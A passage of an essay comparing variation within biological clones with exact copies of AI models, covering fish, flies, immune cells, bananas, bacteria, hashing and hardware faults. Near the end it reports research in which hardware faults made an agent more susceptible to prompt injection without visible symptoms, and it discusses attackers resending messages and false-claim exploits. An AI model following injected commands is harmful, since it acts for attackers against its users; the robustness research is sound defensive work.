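This matters for exploits because V_I consists of persistent differences and V_W of transient ones.

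### Clonal fish in matching tanks

The Amazon molly, another all-female species, is a small freshwater fish well suited to this kind of experiment. A female needs sperm from a related species to start her eggs developing, but her young are clones of her. They need no parental care, so researchers can separate them on the day they are born.

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, raised 31 newborn clonal mollies behind sponge walls that let water and smells through but kept the fish from seeing each other. Seven weeks later they put each fish in a bare round arena on four separate days and measured how far it swam in five minutes. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for roughly 30% of the variance. Another 31 fish that had spent their first week in groups, and 32 that had spent four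 weeks in groups, were no more varied. The clonal mollies differed from one another about as much as the Atlantic mollies, a sexually reproducing species, that the team had tested in a similar way.

Differences in behavior begin early. In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) photographed 26 mollies every three seconds during the day for their first ten weeks. The repeatability of swimming speed from hour to hour was already 0.65 on the first day. Fish that were fast in their first week tended to be fast in their tenth, and the gap between fast and slow fish widened with age. Whatever made them different had probably acted before birth, though Laskowski and colleagues could not rule out some event in the few hours before each fish reached its tank.

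A larger experiment complicates this. Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, tracked 107 mollies from 13 mothers for four weeks and asked how much of the variance came from having different mothers. They added a term for mothers, V_M, and calculated

share due to mothers = V_M / (V_M + V_I + V_W).

Differences between mothers accounted for 66% of the variation in their young's swimming speed, lasting differences between individuals accounted for 6%, and 28% was unexplained. For time spent near a shelter, the corresponding shares were 2%, 27% and 71%. Since all the mothers belonged to one clone, their effect on speed presumably came from something like hormones, nutrients in the egg or inherited chemical marks. It did not come from the mothers' habits, because a mother's own speed did not predict that of her young.

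The two earlier teams looked for an effect of mothers and found none, but one had only seven mothers to compare and the other eight. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that their larger numbers let them separate the effect of mothers from differences between individuals more accurately. If so, some of the variation that the earlier teams attributed to individuals may have been variation between families. The mothers' share of 66% is uncertain, with a plausible range from 37% to 89%. A difference between mothers can last as long as any other, but it leaves sisters alike, so an attacker who can exploit one sister may well be able to exploit them all.

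Gallagher and colleagues also raised about half the fish in water that had passed through a predator's tank. On average, these fish swam a little more slowly and stayed closer to shelter, but the lasting differences among them were as large as those among the other fish.

### Wiring in the brains of flies

Nobody has found the physical cause of the mollies' individuality, but in fruit flies researchers have traced one habit to the wiring of the brain. They let single flies walk between two black stripes on opposite sides of an arena. Some went back and forth almost in a straight line, while others wandered widely. Flies kept their style when the researchers retested them over several days, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.77 between trials.

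Genetic differences did not explain why the flies' paths varied. Flies from lines inbred for 20 generations varied as much as ordinary flies. The researchers also bred the three pairs with the straightest paths and the three pairs with the widest, and both sets of offspring showed the same range of paths.

The researchers then examined the brains of 103 flies whose paths they had recorded, focusing on a group of nerve cells that link the two halves of the visual system. As these cells grow, signals between neighbours randomly determine which of two areas each one connects to, similar to the contest between cells described earlier. The number of cells that reached one of those areas ranged from 6 to 23, often with more on one side than the other. Flies with more lopsided wiring tended to walk straighter. Lopsidedness and path width had a correlation of −0.67, so lopsidedness statistically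 accounts for about 45% of the variance in path width. When the researchers silenced the cells, the correlation vanished. Covering one eye made wandering flies walk straighter, which suggests that lopsided vision helps cause the straight paths.

Chance plays a smaller role in other circuits. *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* describes a set of nerve cells that connect only to the right side in about 95% of flies and to both sides in the rest.

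Anatomical differences caused by developmental noise tend to last, since an animal rarely rebuilds an artery or a nerve once it has formed. Offspring do not inherit these differences, so a crayfish whose artery runs to the left has daughters whose arteries run either way. Each new member of a clone therefore differs from the others from an early age, however few generations separate it from the founder. A mutation, by contrast, takes time to arise but can then spread to a whole branch of the clone.

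### Shuffled genes in immune cells

Most of the differences described so far can affect any part of the body. Vertebrate immune systems also produce random variation in the molecules that recognise invaders.

White blood cells called T cells and B cells have surface receptors, each of which fits only a small fraction of the molecules it might meet. The body needs an enormous variety of receptors because the germs it will encounter are unpredictable. In *V(D)J Recombination and the Evolution of the Adaptive Immune System*, Market and Papavasiliou (2003) point out that if every receptor had its own gene, those genes would take up the entire human genome.

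Each young T or B cell assembles its receptor genes from parts. The genome contains several versions each of segments called V and J and, for some genes, D. Enzymes cut the DNA beside one segment of each kind and discard what lies between, and the cell's repair machinery joins the cut ends. Pogorelyy, Elhanati and colleagues (2017), in *Persisting fetal clonotypes influence the structure and overlap of adult human T cell receptor repertoires*, describe how the cell removes a random number of letters from the ends and inserts random new ones. Six inserted letters can have 4⁶, or 4,096, different sequences, and ten can have more than a million. *The recombinase activating genes* puts the number of possible receptors in the trillions.

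Boehm and Giorgetti (2026), in *The Structure of Vertebrate Antigen Receptor Repertoires*, call the choice of gene segments for antigen receptors "far from random", partly because cells can reach some segments more easily than others. Most of the variety comes from the joins between segments. The body also removes or restrains many of the cells whose receptors would attack its own tissues.

Identical twins show how much a person's set of T-cell receptors depends on chance. Fischer, Stanke and Tümmler (2021), in *VJ Segment Usage of TCR-Beta Repertoire in Monozygotic Cystic Fibrosis Twins*, compared 16 pairs and found that twins tended to use the same gene segments to build their receptors, except in some of the sickest pairs, where repeated lung infections had probably altered the mix. Twins nevertheless have largely different receptors. In *Distinctive properties of identical twins' TCR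 repertoires revealed by high-throughput sequencing*, researchers compared the receptors of three pairs and were surprised to find about as much overlap as between unrelated people.

Pogorelyy and colleagues did find some extra overlap in three pairs of twins when they looked at receptor genes that had failed. If a cell first assembles a useless receptor gene, it can assemble another on its other chromosome, and the failed version stays in its DNA. Infections cannot favour a receptor that does not work, so twins should share failed versions only by coincidence. By this test, about 17% of the failed sequences that twins shared were not coincidences, and many were so improbable that two people would hardly ever make them independently. The researchers concluded that the twins had exchanged blood cells in the womb. If so, much of the extra similarity would come from those cells rather than from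 having the same genes.

Overlap also depends on whether researchers compare one half of the T-cell receptor or both. Shugay, Bolotin and colleagues (2013), in *Huge Overlap of Individual TCR Beta Repertoires*, cite an estimate that any two people share at least 14,000 variants of one half. Matches across both halves are very rare in unrelated people and much more common in twins, though still a small fraction of all their receptors.

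These differences can last for decades. Pogorelyy and colleagues estimated that common T-cell lineages from before birth dwindle with a characteristic time of 37 years, so over a third would remain after 37 years. Children do not inherit the differences, because only developing immune cells, not eggs or sperm, shuffle these genes. An infection can make a person's set of receptors more effective. The cells that recognise the germ multiply, and some survive as memory cells, which may make it harder for the same germ to infect that person again.

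Different receptors do not guarantee different outcomes, however. *Adaptive immune response of identical twins to live vaccine* (2018), from the Russian institute IBCh, reports on twins who received the same live vaccine. Every twin responded, each with a nearly unique set of about a thousand T cell lineages, though twins' sets overlapped more than strangers' did. Random receptors may protect a population mainly by making it hard for any germ to evade every receptor in even one body, and less by ensuring that some members resist a given germ.

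Twins also share the immune defences that do not depend on shuffled genes. Boehm and Giorgetti describe the older, innate part of the immune system as practically identical throughout a species, because its components are encoded directly by inherited genes. T cells also depend on inherited molecules, since they recognise a fragment of a virus only when another cell displays it on a molecule called MHC. Identical twins inherit the same MHC genes, so a fragment that one twin's cells cannot display is likely to escape the T cells of both. Most of the clones in this comparison, including aspens, bananas and marbled crayfish, have no shuffled receptors, but Amazon mollies can make them because they are vertebrates.

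## Whether variation within a clone protects it from disease

Variation within a clone protects it from disease only if some of the differences stop a pathogen from infecting plants or animals it could otherwise infect. Bananas provide the best-known evidence that they often don't, and some of the best evidence that they occasionally do.

### Gros Michel and Cavendish

In the first half of the twentieth century, Fusarium wilt, also known as Panama disease, ruined the export trade in Gros Michel, a banana clone like Cavendish. The fungus lives in soil, enters the plant through its roots and grows into the vessels that carry water upward. The leaves turn yellow, starting with the oldest, and the plant dies. Fungicides do not control the disease. *Fusarium Tropical Race 4 in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Munhoz, Vargas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the spores can survive in soil for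 up to 30 years without a banana plant. Exporters eventually replaced Gros Michel with Cavendish, which resists race 1, the strain responsible.

Cavendish does not resist a second strain, tropical race 4, which researchers recognised in South-East Asia in the early 1990s. Munhoz and colleagues count 23 affected countries. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2019) report in *Assessing Variations in Host Resistance to Fusarium oxysporum f sp. cubense* that the strain can cause disease in every type of Cavendish.

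The survey of Cavendish plants described earlier found mutations that distinguish one plant from another, and Gros Michel must have had its own. Farmers in Latin America still grow Gros Michel for local markets, but hidden variation does not seem to be the reason. Munhoz and colleagues describe farmers with contaminated land changing crops, switching to resistant varieties or looking for clean soil.

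A plant can have many mutations and still lack one that protects it from a disease. Dale, James and colleagues (2017), in *Transgenic Cavendish bananas with resistance to Fusarium wilt tropical race 4*, studied RGA2, a gene from a wild banana that resists tropical race 4. Grand Nain, a variety of Cavendish, already has three slightly different versions of this gene, but they are not very active. The researchers inserted the wild gene into Grand Nain and grew the plants for three years in a contaminated field in northern Australia. All eight plants of the best modified line stayed healthy, while seven of the eight ordinary plants developed the disease. The gene was about ten times as active in that line as in ordinary Grand Nain. Dale and colleagues think other Cavendish varieties probably have the same underactive gene. If so, mutations elsewhere in the genome may not correct a weakness that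 the whole clone inherited.

Some susceptible plants survive for years by luck. The trial also included 27 plants of another ordinary Cavendish variety, Williams. Nine of them were still free of symptoms at the end, but some of the nine had probably just not caught the disease yet, because the number of diseased plants had risen at every inspection since the first cases appeared. Researchers have to expose a plant, or copies of it, again to show that it is resistant.

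### Screening for resistant plants in Taiwan

ProMusa's *Taiwan Banana Research Institute (TBRI)* describes how the institute searched for mutants of Pei-Chiao, a local Cavendish variety, that could resist tropical race 4. The staff multiplied the plants in tissue culture, which raises the mutation rate, and planted them in infested fields. In 1984 they planted about 20,000 plantlets in a one-hectare field whose soil contained 300 to 1,000 spores or other infectious pieces of fungus per gram, and selected six. In later years, the institute found two or three worthwhile plants for every 10,000 it tested.

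These plants show that members of a clone can differ in their resistance to a disease, but this variation did little to help the population. Even if the institute overlooked ten resistant plants for every one it selected, the fungus could still have infected more than 99% of the field. The plantlets were uniformly exploitable by the definition used here, although tissue culture had given them more mutations than usual.

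The institute had to distinguish resistant plants from lucky ones. In *Somaclonal Variation*, Tang describes a version of the programme that exposed young plants to the fungus in pots. The researchers multiplied the plants that seemed resistant and then evaluated the copies. Copies of a lucky plant should catch the disease as often as any other Cavendish, but most copies of a plant with a protective mutation should have that mutation too.

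In at least one line, some resistance lasted through several rounds of copying and selection. A selection from one of the early variants became Tai-Chiao No. 1, which the institute registered in 1992. Tang's programme then found a plant that was about 70 centimetres shorter and so less likely to blow over. It became Tai-Chiao No. 3. *Selection of a New Somaclone Cultivar 'Tai-Chiao No. 5'* describes a further selection released in 2007, which kept the moderate resistance of No. 3 and was less susceptible to an insect pest.

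People selected the plants at every stage. Most of the early variants grew or fruited in ways that made them less suitable for export, so the institute kept searching among their copies for better ones. A farmer found the variant Formosana after noticing healthy plants among diseased ones. He traced them to a sucker from a neighbour, which came from one of the institute's variants. He told the institute, which confirmed the resistance and registered Formosana in 2002. If nobody had noticed and multiplied it, a resistant plant in a dying plantation would have done little to save the crop.

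It is hard to say how much of the resistance came from tissue culture. Focus Taiwan, a news service, reports that the institute took buds from trees that already seemed less affected by the disease. ProMusa adds that six more variants came from underground stems that staff collected in different places. Some of the useful mutations may therefore have arisen in farmers' fields. Resistant plants are probably even rarer in plantations grown from ordinary suckers, since these do not go through the stage that raises the mutation rate.

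### What the resistant plants had lost

Hou, Tsai and colleagues (2022) compared three of the resistant varieties with Pei-Chiao in *Cultivar-specific markers, mutations, and chimerisim of Cavendish banana somaclonal variants*. They were looking for single-letter differences in DNA, but in all three varieties they also found signs that whole stretches of a chromosome were missing.

Cavendish has three copies of each chromosome, and they are not identical. At many positions, two copies have one letter and the third has another, so sequencing machines read the two letters in a ratio of about 2:1. If a plant loses one copy of a stretch, the machines read only one letter at positions where the lost copy had the odd letter, and equal numbers of both where it had the matching one. Hou and colleagues found long runs of positions where the ratio had changed in one of these two ways.

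Tai-Chiao No. 5 had lost one copy of a stretch of chromosome 4 about 26,000 letters long, containing six genes. Formosana had lost one copy of a much larger stretch, on chromosome 5, with 1.82 million letters and 213 genes. This stretch contained 492 of the 594 positions at which Formosana differed from Pei-Chiao. A single loss had therefore produced most of the differences, which is another reason not to judge a clone's protection by counting the letters that vary.

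Tai-Chiao No. 7 plants did not all have the same losses. When the researchers tested the roots of 54 young plants, 50 had lost part of the stretch missing in Formosana, and the other four had lost a different piece of the same chromosome. Hou and colleagues do not know whether both kinds of plant resist the disease.

Three older plants of Tai-Chiao No. 7 were also mosaics. Every sample from their roots and underground stems had the loss that overlaps with Formosana's, but most samples from their leaves and upper stems still contained traces of the missing copy. Hou and colleagues suspect that the plants' skin layer had kept it. The retained copy may matter little for Fusarium wilt, because the fungus enters through the roots. A loss only in the skin of the leaves would probably have been much less useful.

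Losing genes can make a plant healthier, because some genes hold back its defences and a pathogen may depend on others to infect it. The losses in Formosana and Tai-Chiao No. 7 overlap on part of chromosome 5, so that region was an obvious place to look for such genes. But so many genes were missing there that the overlap alone could not identify the important ones.

Better evidence comes from a later Academia Sinica study, *The Taiwan Banana Genome Studies Reveal Breeding Solutions to Combat Fusarium Wilt* (2025). It reports that several resistant lines have fewer copies of the genes for certain calcium pumps, which restrain the plant's immune response. Silencing these genes in Pei-Chiao strengthened its defences and made it significantly more resistant to the wilt. This suggests that losing copies of the genes causes at least part of the lines' resistance. According to FreshPlaza's *Taiwan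 develops TC9 banana resistant to Panama disease*, the institute has since used the findings to breed a new commercial variety.

Losses this large are very different from the scattered single-letter changes that build up in a wild clone. Two Pando stems might differ by about 20 seriously damaged genes, but Formosana lost one copy of ten times that many genes in a single stretch. The walnut embryos also suggest that such large changes may arise far more often in a laboratory than in a forest. The Taiwanese bananas are therefore a poor guide to how often resistance arises in wild clones.

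### Conflicting trials of Formosana

Hou and colleagues describe Formosana's resistance as high and stable. Growers in the Philippines and Mozambique have adopted Formosana, but it has performed much worse in Australia.

In the trial by Dale and colleagues, 11 of the 16 Formosana plants (69%) had the disease after three years, compared with 67% of the Williams plants. With only 16 plants, Formosana's true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%, so it may have had a moderate advantage that the trial was too small to detect. A very strong advantage is hard to reconcile with the result, at least under the conditions in that field.

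In *Banana Cultivar Field Screening for Resistance to Fusarium oxysporum f.sp. cubense* (2021), Mintoff, Nguyen and colleagues tested 24 varieties in the same part of Australia over two crops. The second crop grew from the same plants as the first, because a banana plant sends up a new stem from its base after each stem fruits. In the first crop, significantly fewer Formosana plants than Williams plants had the disease or died of it, and the researchers rated Formosana as intermediate. In the second crop, the two varieties did not differ significantly, and the researchers rated both as very susceptible. Another Taiwanese variant, GCTCV 215, had no symptoms in either crop, so Formosana's result does not discredit the whole programme.

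One possible explanation is the amount of fungus. Dale and colleagues buried a piece of diseased banana stem between each pair of plants, and Mintoff and colleagues put 200 millilitres of fungus-covered millet into every planting hole. Chen and colleagues list one field study that rated Formosana resistant and another that rated it susceptible. They concluded from their own experiments that resistance depends partly on the dose. Formosana may resist the disease for one crop, or against a smaller amount of fungus, without being immune.

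The plants in different trials may also have differed slightly, as with Tai-Chiao No. 7. This seems less likely, because the three Formosana samples that Hou and colleagues sequenced all had the same loss. If the dose is the explanation, a mutation can produce a lasting difference between members of a clone, even if that difference disappears under a heavier attack.

### A eucalyptus branch and dormant bacteria

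Resistance can also vary within a single tree. In a well-known Australian case, beetles stripped a yellow box eucalyptus of nearly all its leaves but left one branch almost untouched. The leaves on that branch contained a different mixture of oils from those on the rest of the tree. Unlike most of the mutations in Pando, whatever had changed in this branch affected a trait that matters to leaf-eating insects, but it did not protect the other branches. A cutting from the resistant branch might well have grown into a resistant tree, but this again would have depended on someone taking one.

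Bacteria can survive antibiotics without any mutation. If a researcher grows a culture from one bacterium and treats it with an antibiotic, a tiny fraction of the cells, called persisters, often survives. Many of them were dormant or growing very slowly when the drug arrived. Penicillin, for example, kills bacteria by disrupting how they build their cell walls, so it does little to a cell that isn't building any. When persisters start growing again, their descendants are as vulnerable as the original culture, and a second treatment kills nearly all of them but again leaves a small fraction alive.

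Despite their name, persisters therefore have only a transient difference, provided that enough time passes between treatments for the dormant cells to wake.

A few persisters can be enough to save a bacterial population, because one surviving bacterium can produce millions of descendants within a day. Six resistant banana plants in a field of 20,000 cannot refill it that quickly for the farmer. Whether protection is common enough therefore depends on the aim. A very small protected fraction may keep a clone from dying out, but it leaves most of the clone's members exposed to disease.

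### Bacteria with 48 kinds of immunity

Variation can protect a population much more effectively when many of its members have different defences. Many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR, which stores short pieces of viral DNA called spacers. Each spacer allows the cell to recognise and cut matching DNA if the virus attacks again. A single-letter change in the matching DNA can let the virus escape.

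van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016), in *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, tested whether it helps a population to have many different spacers. They exposed one strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* to a virus and isolated 48 clones that had become immune through CRISPR. Bacteria tend to pick up spacers from different parts of a virus, so the clones generally recognised it in different ways. The researchers then grew each clone alone, and also made equal mixtures of 6, 12, 24 and 48 clones. They added the virus, together with a rival strain that was immune for another reason, and followed the cultures for three days.

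The virus remained abundant in 44 of the 48 cultures with a single clone but died out in all six cultures with the full mixture. All 48 clones were immune to the original virus, so the difference was not due to better initial immunity in the mixture. Within two days, however, a changed form of the virus that could infect the clone appeared in 43 of the single-clone cultures. The researchers found no such form in the mixtures of 24 or 48 clones.

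The explanation is that a changed virus could infect few cells in the full mixture. A virus that could get past one clone's spacer could infect every CRISPR-immune cell in a culture of that clone, but only about 2% of the CRISPR-immune cells in the mixture, because the other clones had different spacers. Most infections in the mixture would therefore fail, and each failed infection destroyed the virus.

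Combining the defences of several clones helped more than the best clone's defence did alone. The virus never infected five of the clones, and larger mixtures were more likely to contain one of them. To check whether this explained the mixtures' success, van Houte and colleagues compared each mixture with the best of its members grown alone. The mixtures still had an additional growth advantage of about 50% in competition with the rival strain.

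Variation in the spacers protected the bacteria only when the virus had to get past them. The researchers repeated the experiment with a virus that carried a gene for disabling CRISPR. That virus survived no matter how many different spacers the cultures contained, because the variation no longer affected whether it could infect the bacteria.

In the simulations in *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of different types of CRISPR-Cas systems*, the virus was likely to die out if the bacteria's initial spacer diversity was above a certain threshold, and unlikely to die out if it was below.

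These bacteria had an advantage over a banana clone because CRISPR adds new DNA at the place in the genome that determines whether a virus can infect the cell. The shuffling of receptor genes in vertebrates is similarly targeted. Mutations in a banana can occur almost anywhere in its genome, so most don't affect resistance to Fusarium wilt.

### How much diversity helps on average

Both the banana and bacteria cases are consistent with the idea that variation protects a population if it affects resistance to the pathogen and is common enough. The resistant plants in Taiwan met the first condition but were too rare to meet the second. The bacteria facing the virus that disabled CRISPR had plenty of variation, but in a trait that no longer protected them.

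A few striking cases could be misleading, so it is worth comparing them with the wider literature. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined the results of 102 studies. For much of the analysis they used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (mean parasitism in diverse populations − mean parasitism in uniform populations) / standard deviation.

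A negative value means the diverse populations had less disease. *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* (Paplauskas, 2026) later used a similar measure to analyse 211 results from animals and bacteria.

| Analysis | Hosts | Effect of diversity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson and Nguyen | Crops, in experiments | −1.95 | −3.64 to −0.25 |
| Gibson and Nguyen | Other hosts, in experiments | −0.42 | −0.77 to −0.07 |
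| Gibson and Nguyen | Natural populations | −0.17 | −0.62 to 0.28 |
| Paplauskas | Animals and bacteria, all studies | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.02 |
| Paplauskas | Asexual hosts only | −0.36 | −1.62 to 0.91 |

In more familiar terms, diversity reduced disease by about half in the crop experiments and by about a fifth in the experiments on other hosts. Gibson and Nguyen also converted the result of an earlier meta-analysis by Ekroth and colleagues to the same scale and got −0.35. The analyses share many of their studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Paplauskas built his dataset by combining the other two and leaving out the plants.

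The large effect in crops fits the rule, because breeders often know which varieties resist which diseases and can choose a mixture whose members differ in resistance. Crop resistance also often depends on single genes with large effects. In natural populations, where nobody chooses the mixture, Gibson and Nguyen found no consistent relationship between diversity and disease.

Paplauskas found that genetic diversity significantly reduced the success of parasites that infect only one host species, but not of parasites that infect several. He could not directly measure how much a parasite depends on the details of its host's genes, so he treated a narrow range of hosts as a sign of that dependence. If he is right, genetic variation protects better against pathogens that need a close match with their host than against those that can infect many kinds of host.

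For asexual hosts, the interval is so wide that the true effect could be a large benefit, a large harm or nothing at all. Even a precise figure would not measure the protection that comes from variation within one clone. These studies usually compare a population of one genotype with a population of several, and the members of the single-genotype population already differ in their somatic mutations, epigenetics and development. The same is true of the crop experiments, which included clonal crops such as potatoes. On average, mixtures of varieties had half as much disease as single varieties, despite the hidden variation within each single variety. To find out how much disease that hidden variation prevented, researchers would need to compare an ordinary clone with one whose members were exactly alike, which nobody knows how to grow.

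## What a digital copy preserves, and how exactly

Loading one language model onto a thousand servers comes very close to making a clone whose members are exactly alike. Computers copy more accurately than cells do, and they copy the model after it has been trained, whereas a cloned organism receives a genome and has to develop all over again.

### A recipe or a finished mind

An exact copy of an adult marbled crayfish would have its artery on the same side as the original, but the animal's own daughters might not. A thousand emulations of one fruit fly's brain would all start with the same lopsided wiring and presumably the same habit of walking straight.

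Training a language model also involves chance. Developers usually start from random weights and show the model its training text in a shuffled order. A program generates these random choices from a single starting number, called the seed. Two models trained with the same code, text and settings but different seeds differ in almost all their weights. They are the closest machine counterpart to two members of a biological clone. The shared code, text and settings correspond to the genome, and the seed corresponds to developmental noise.

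Suppose a company trains twenty models from one recipe, and one of them, because of its random seed, accepts any user's claim to be a locksmith. If the company deploys all twenty, a false claim works on one in twenty. If it deploys twenty copies of that one model, the claim works on all of them. Copying preserves lucky accidents too, so the company could instead test the twenty models and copy the most cautious. A crayfish breeder can't do this with arteries, because a crayfish's clones don't inherit the chance differences in its arteries.

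The owner of a digital mind can even repeat the chance details of its training. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, does this when training its models. Its engineers record the random choices and fix the order in which the chips add numbers. If they then repeat a stretch of training from the same saved state, healthy hardware gives a result identical in every bit. These measures have almost no effect on training speed.

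Some accidents of training come from faulty hardware. ByteDance's engineers started ten runs from the same saved state, and in six of them the model's error rate suddenly jumped, at different points. The cause was a chip that sometimes miscalculated. If a company saves a model after such a jump and releases it, every exact copy will include the damage.

### How a computer copies bits

A memory cell typically stores a bit as an electric charge. To copy the bit, a circuit only has to detect whether the charge is above or below a threshold and write a 1 or 0 in the new place. A charge that has leaked a little still counts as a 1, and its copy gets a full charge. Copying therefore removes small imperfections, whereas the hiss on a cassette tape gets worse with each copy. DNA has the same advantage, because a letter can be a C or a T but never something in between.

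Occasionally a charge leaks past the threshold, or a stray particle flips a bit. The simplest protection is a parity bit, an extra bit chosen to make the number of 1s even. The data 1001 already has two 1s, so its parity bit is 0. If one bit flips, the number of 1s becomes odd, so the computer can detect the error but can't identify which bit flipped.

In 1950 Richard Hamming, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a way to find the bad bit by using several overlapping parity checks. His code stores four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit string and uses positions 1, 2 and 4 for parity. The data 1001 becomes 0011001. If the sixth bit flips, the computer reads 0011011 and gets these results:

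| Check | Positions it covers | Bits found there | Number of 1s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | passes |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | fails |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | fails |

Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, so the computer flips the sixth bit back. But if two bits flip, the sum gives the wrong position and the "correction" adds a third error. Designers of computer memory therefore often add one more parity bit for the whole string, which lets the computer detect a double error but not repair it. Memory protected this way is called error-correcting memory, or ECC memory.

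Some errors still get through. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2007 study at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, in which computers wrote about 97 petabytes of data and permanently corrupted 128 megabytes. At that rate, an unchecked copy of a one-terabyte model would contain about 1,200 wrong bytes on average.

### Checking every copy against one master

To catch such errors, a computer can calculate a short number from the whole file and compare it with the number for the original. A simple checksum, such as the sum of all the bytes, detects many accidents but misses errors that cancel each other out. A cryptographic hash mixes the bits much more thoroughly. SHA-256, a widely used hash standardized by NIST, the US standards agency, turns a file of almost any length into a 256-bit digest. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the digest, and constructing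 two different files with the same digest is impractical.

The owner of a model calculates the digest of the master file once. Each computer that receives a copy calculates the copy's digest and, if the two digests differ, deletes the file and fetches it again. An attacker who can replace the file might also replace the published digest, so OpenSSF, an open-source security organisation, has a format in which the publisher digitally signs a list of all the model's files and their digests. NVIDIA signs each model version in its catalogue this way.

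Cells check their copying too. Enzymes compare a new strand of DNA with the old one and replace most of the letters that do not fit. If they miss a mistake, the strand with the wrong letter becomes the pattern for a new partner at the next division. The letters on the two strands now fit together, and the cell has no other record of the original letter. Later divisions copy the mistake and can add new ones.

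A chain of files could go wrong in the same way if each computer compared its copy only with the previous one, since a stored file can decay before the next computer copies it. Comparing every copy with the master's digest prevents this, however long the chain is.

The difference in scale is enormous. At the cottonwood's mutation rate, a single lineage of Pando's stems would gain about 1,900 mutations in 10,000 years. Suppose that people copy a model once a day for the same 10,000 years, always from the previous day's copy, and that the first attempt goes wrong every single day. A corrupted file has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching the master's digest by accident, so the expected number of corrupted files that pass the check is

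3,650,000 × 2⁻²⁵⁶ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷¹.

The actual risk is much higher than this and comes from people and software. Somebody may skip the check, or a program may check one file and load another. A faulty processor that miscalculates the digest is less of a worry, because the wrong digest will almost never match the expected one and the computer will fetch the file again.

Stored copies of a mind template can be almost free of the hidden variation found in biological clones, as long as their owners check each copy's hash against the master's. But a matching hash doesn't show whether the master was any good, or what happens to the weights after a server loads them.

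### Memory faults after loading

A server may keep a model's weights in memory for weeks. If a bit flips during that time and the error-correcting memory misses it, the server runs a slightly different model from its neighbours. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe one such flip during training at ByteDance in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, saved a number in memory and read it back with one bit changed, and the memory's protection reported no error.

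Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested how hardware faults affect a model's behaviour. They chose one weight at random, flipped two of its bits and had the model carry out tasks with software tools. They repeated this more than 4,300 times with different faults and compared the results with more than 2,400 fault-free runs. Some faults made the model repeat a single word or fragment until it hit its length limit. Others left its writing fluent but made it get an amount or an instruction wrong.

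One set of tasks included prompt injections, commands that an attacker hides in a message or web page for the model to read. In runs where the model still did its job, the faults had little effect on average on how often the attacks succeeded. For the main model, the success rate was 32.7% without faults and 32.5% with them, and the rates for the other two models changed by less than two percentage points.

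That average includes some faults that matter. Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had led to a successful attack and tested the damaged model on every task. The attacks' success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. The model did its ordinary work as well as before, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect anything. The researchers picked this fault because it had already caused trouble, so the result shows that two flipped bits can do this much harm, but not how often they do.

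A fault of this kind makes a copy differ from the others for as long as the damaged weights stay in memory. Reloading the model from an undamaged file removes the fault. Unlike a mutation in an aspen root, it does not spread to new instances on other servers, because they start from the master copy.

### Processors that silently miscalculate

A chip can also hold the right weights but make mistakes when computing with them. Engineers call this silent data corruption, because the program finishes normally and nothing reports an error. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it affects about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres, with rates ranging from 318 to 1,857 per million depending on the type of machine. Meta (2025) also reports about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared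 with one per million for the older problem of bits flipped by causes such as radiation.

Even a faulty chip usually computes correctly. In Google's tests, the median faulty processor produced about one incorrect output every seven weeks of checking (820,000 per billion hours). The median for faulty AI chips was similar.

The newest figures come from ByteDance. Lei and colleagues detected 18 incidents of silent corruption, from 13 faulty GPUs, over 35 million GPU-hours of training, or roughly one incident every eight days for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure. As engineers removed the faulty chips, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second.

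These chips had already passed a strict inspection before training began. Some faults are very hard to trigger because they appear only with certain calculations and ranges of numbers. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one GPU that was known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. Other faults develop with age, and once a chip starts to miscalculate, it usually gets worse. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and found that 40% of the faults appeared around a year after the chips entered service.

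Error-correcting memory doesn't help much here because it protects stored bits, not arithmetic. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated GPU faults at NVIDIA and found, in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, that fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors changed just one bit. To find a bad chip, Zheng and colleagues had two groups of GPUs do the same work and compared hashes of the results, which should match exactly. Files are checked the same way, but doing every calculation twice takes too much computation for most everyday use.

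A chip that miscalculates has a lasting defect, but its errors come and go. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same GPUs. One GPU passed every test after a restart, and then its fault returned a month later. A conversation can also move from one chip to another, so an attacker whose message fails because of a miscalculation can usually send it again and reach a healthy chip. If only about one chip in a thousand is defective, even a defect that blocked an exploit every time would leave 99.9% of the chips running the model as its developers intended.

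### Reduced-precision versions

People also change templates on purpose. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but a model stored this way may be too large for a phone or laptop. Quantisation makes it smaller by rounding the weights. In a 4-bit version, each weight takes one of sixteen values within its group, and the file shrinks to about a quarter of its size. The new file has a different hash, so it is a new template rather than a faulty copy of the old one, and its own copies can be just as exact.

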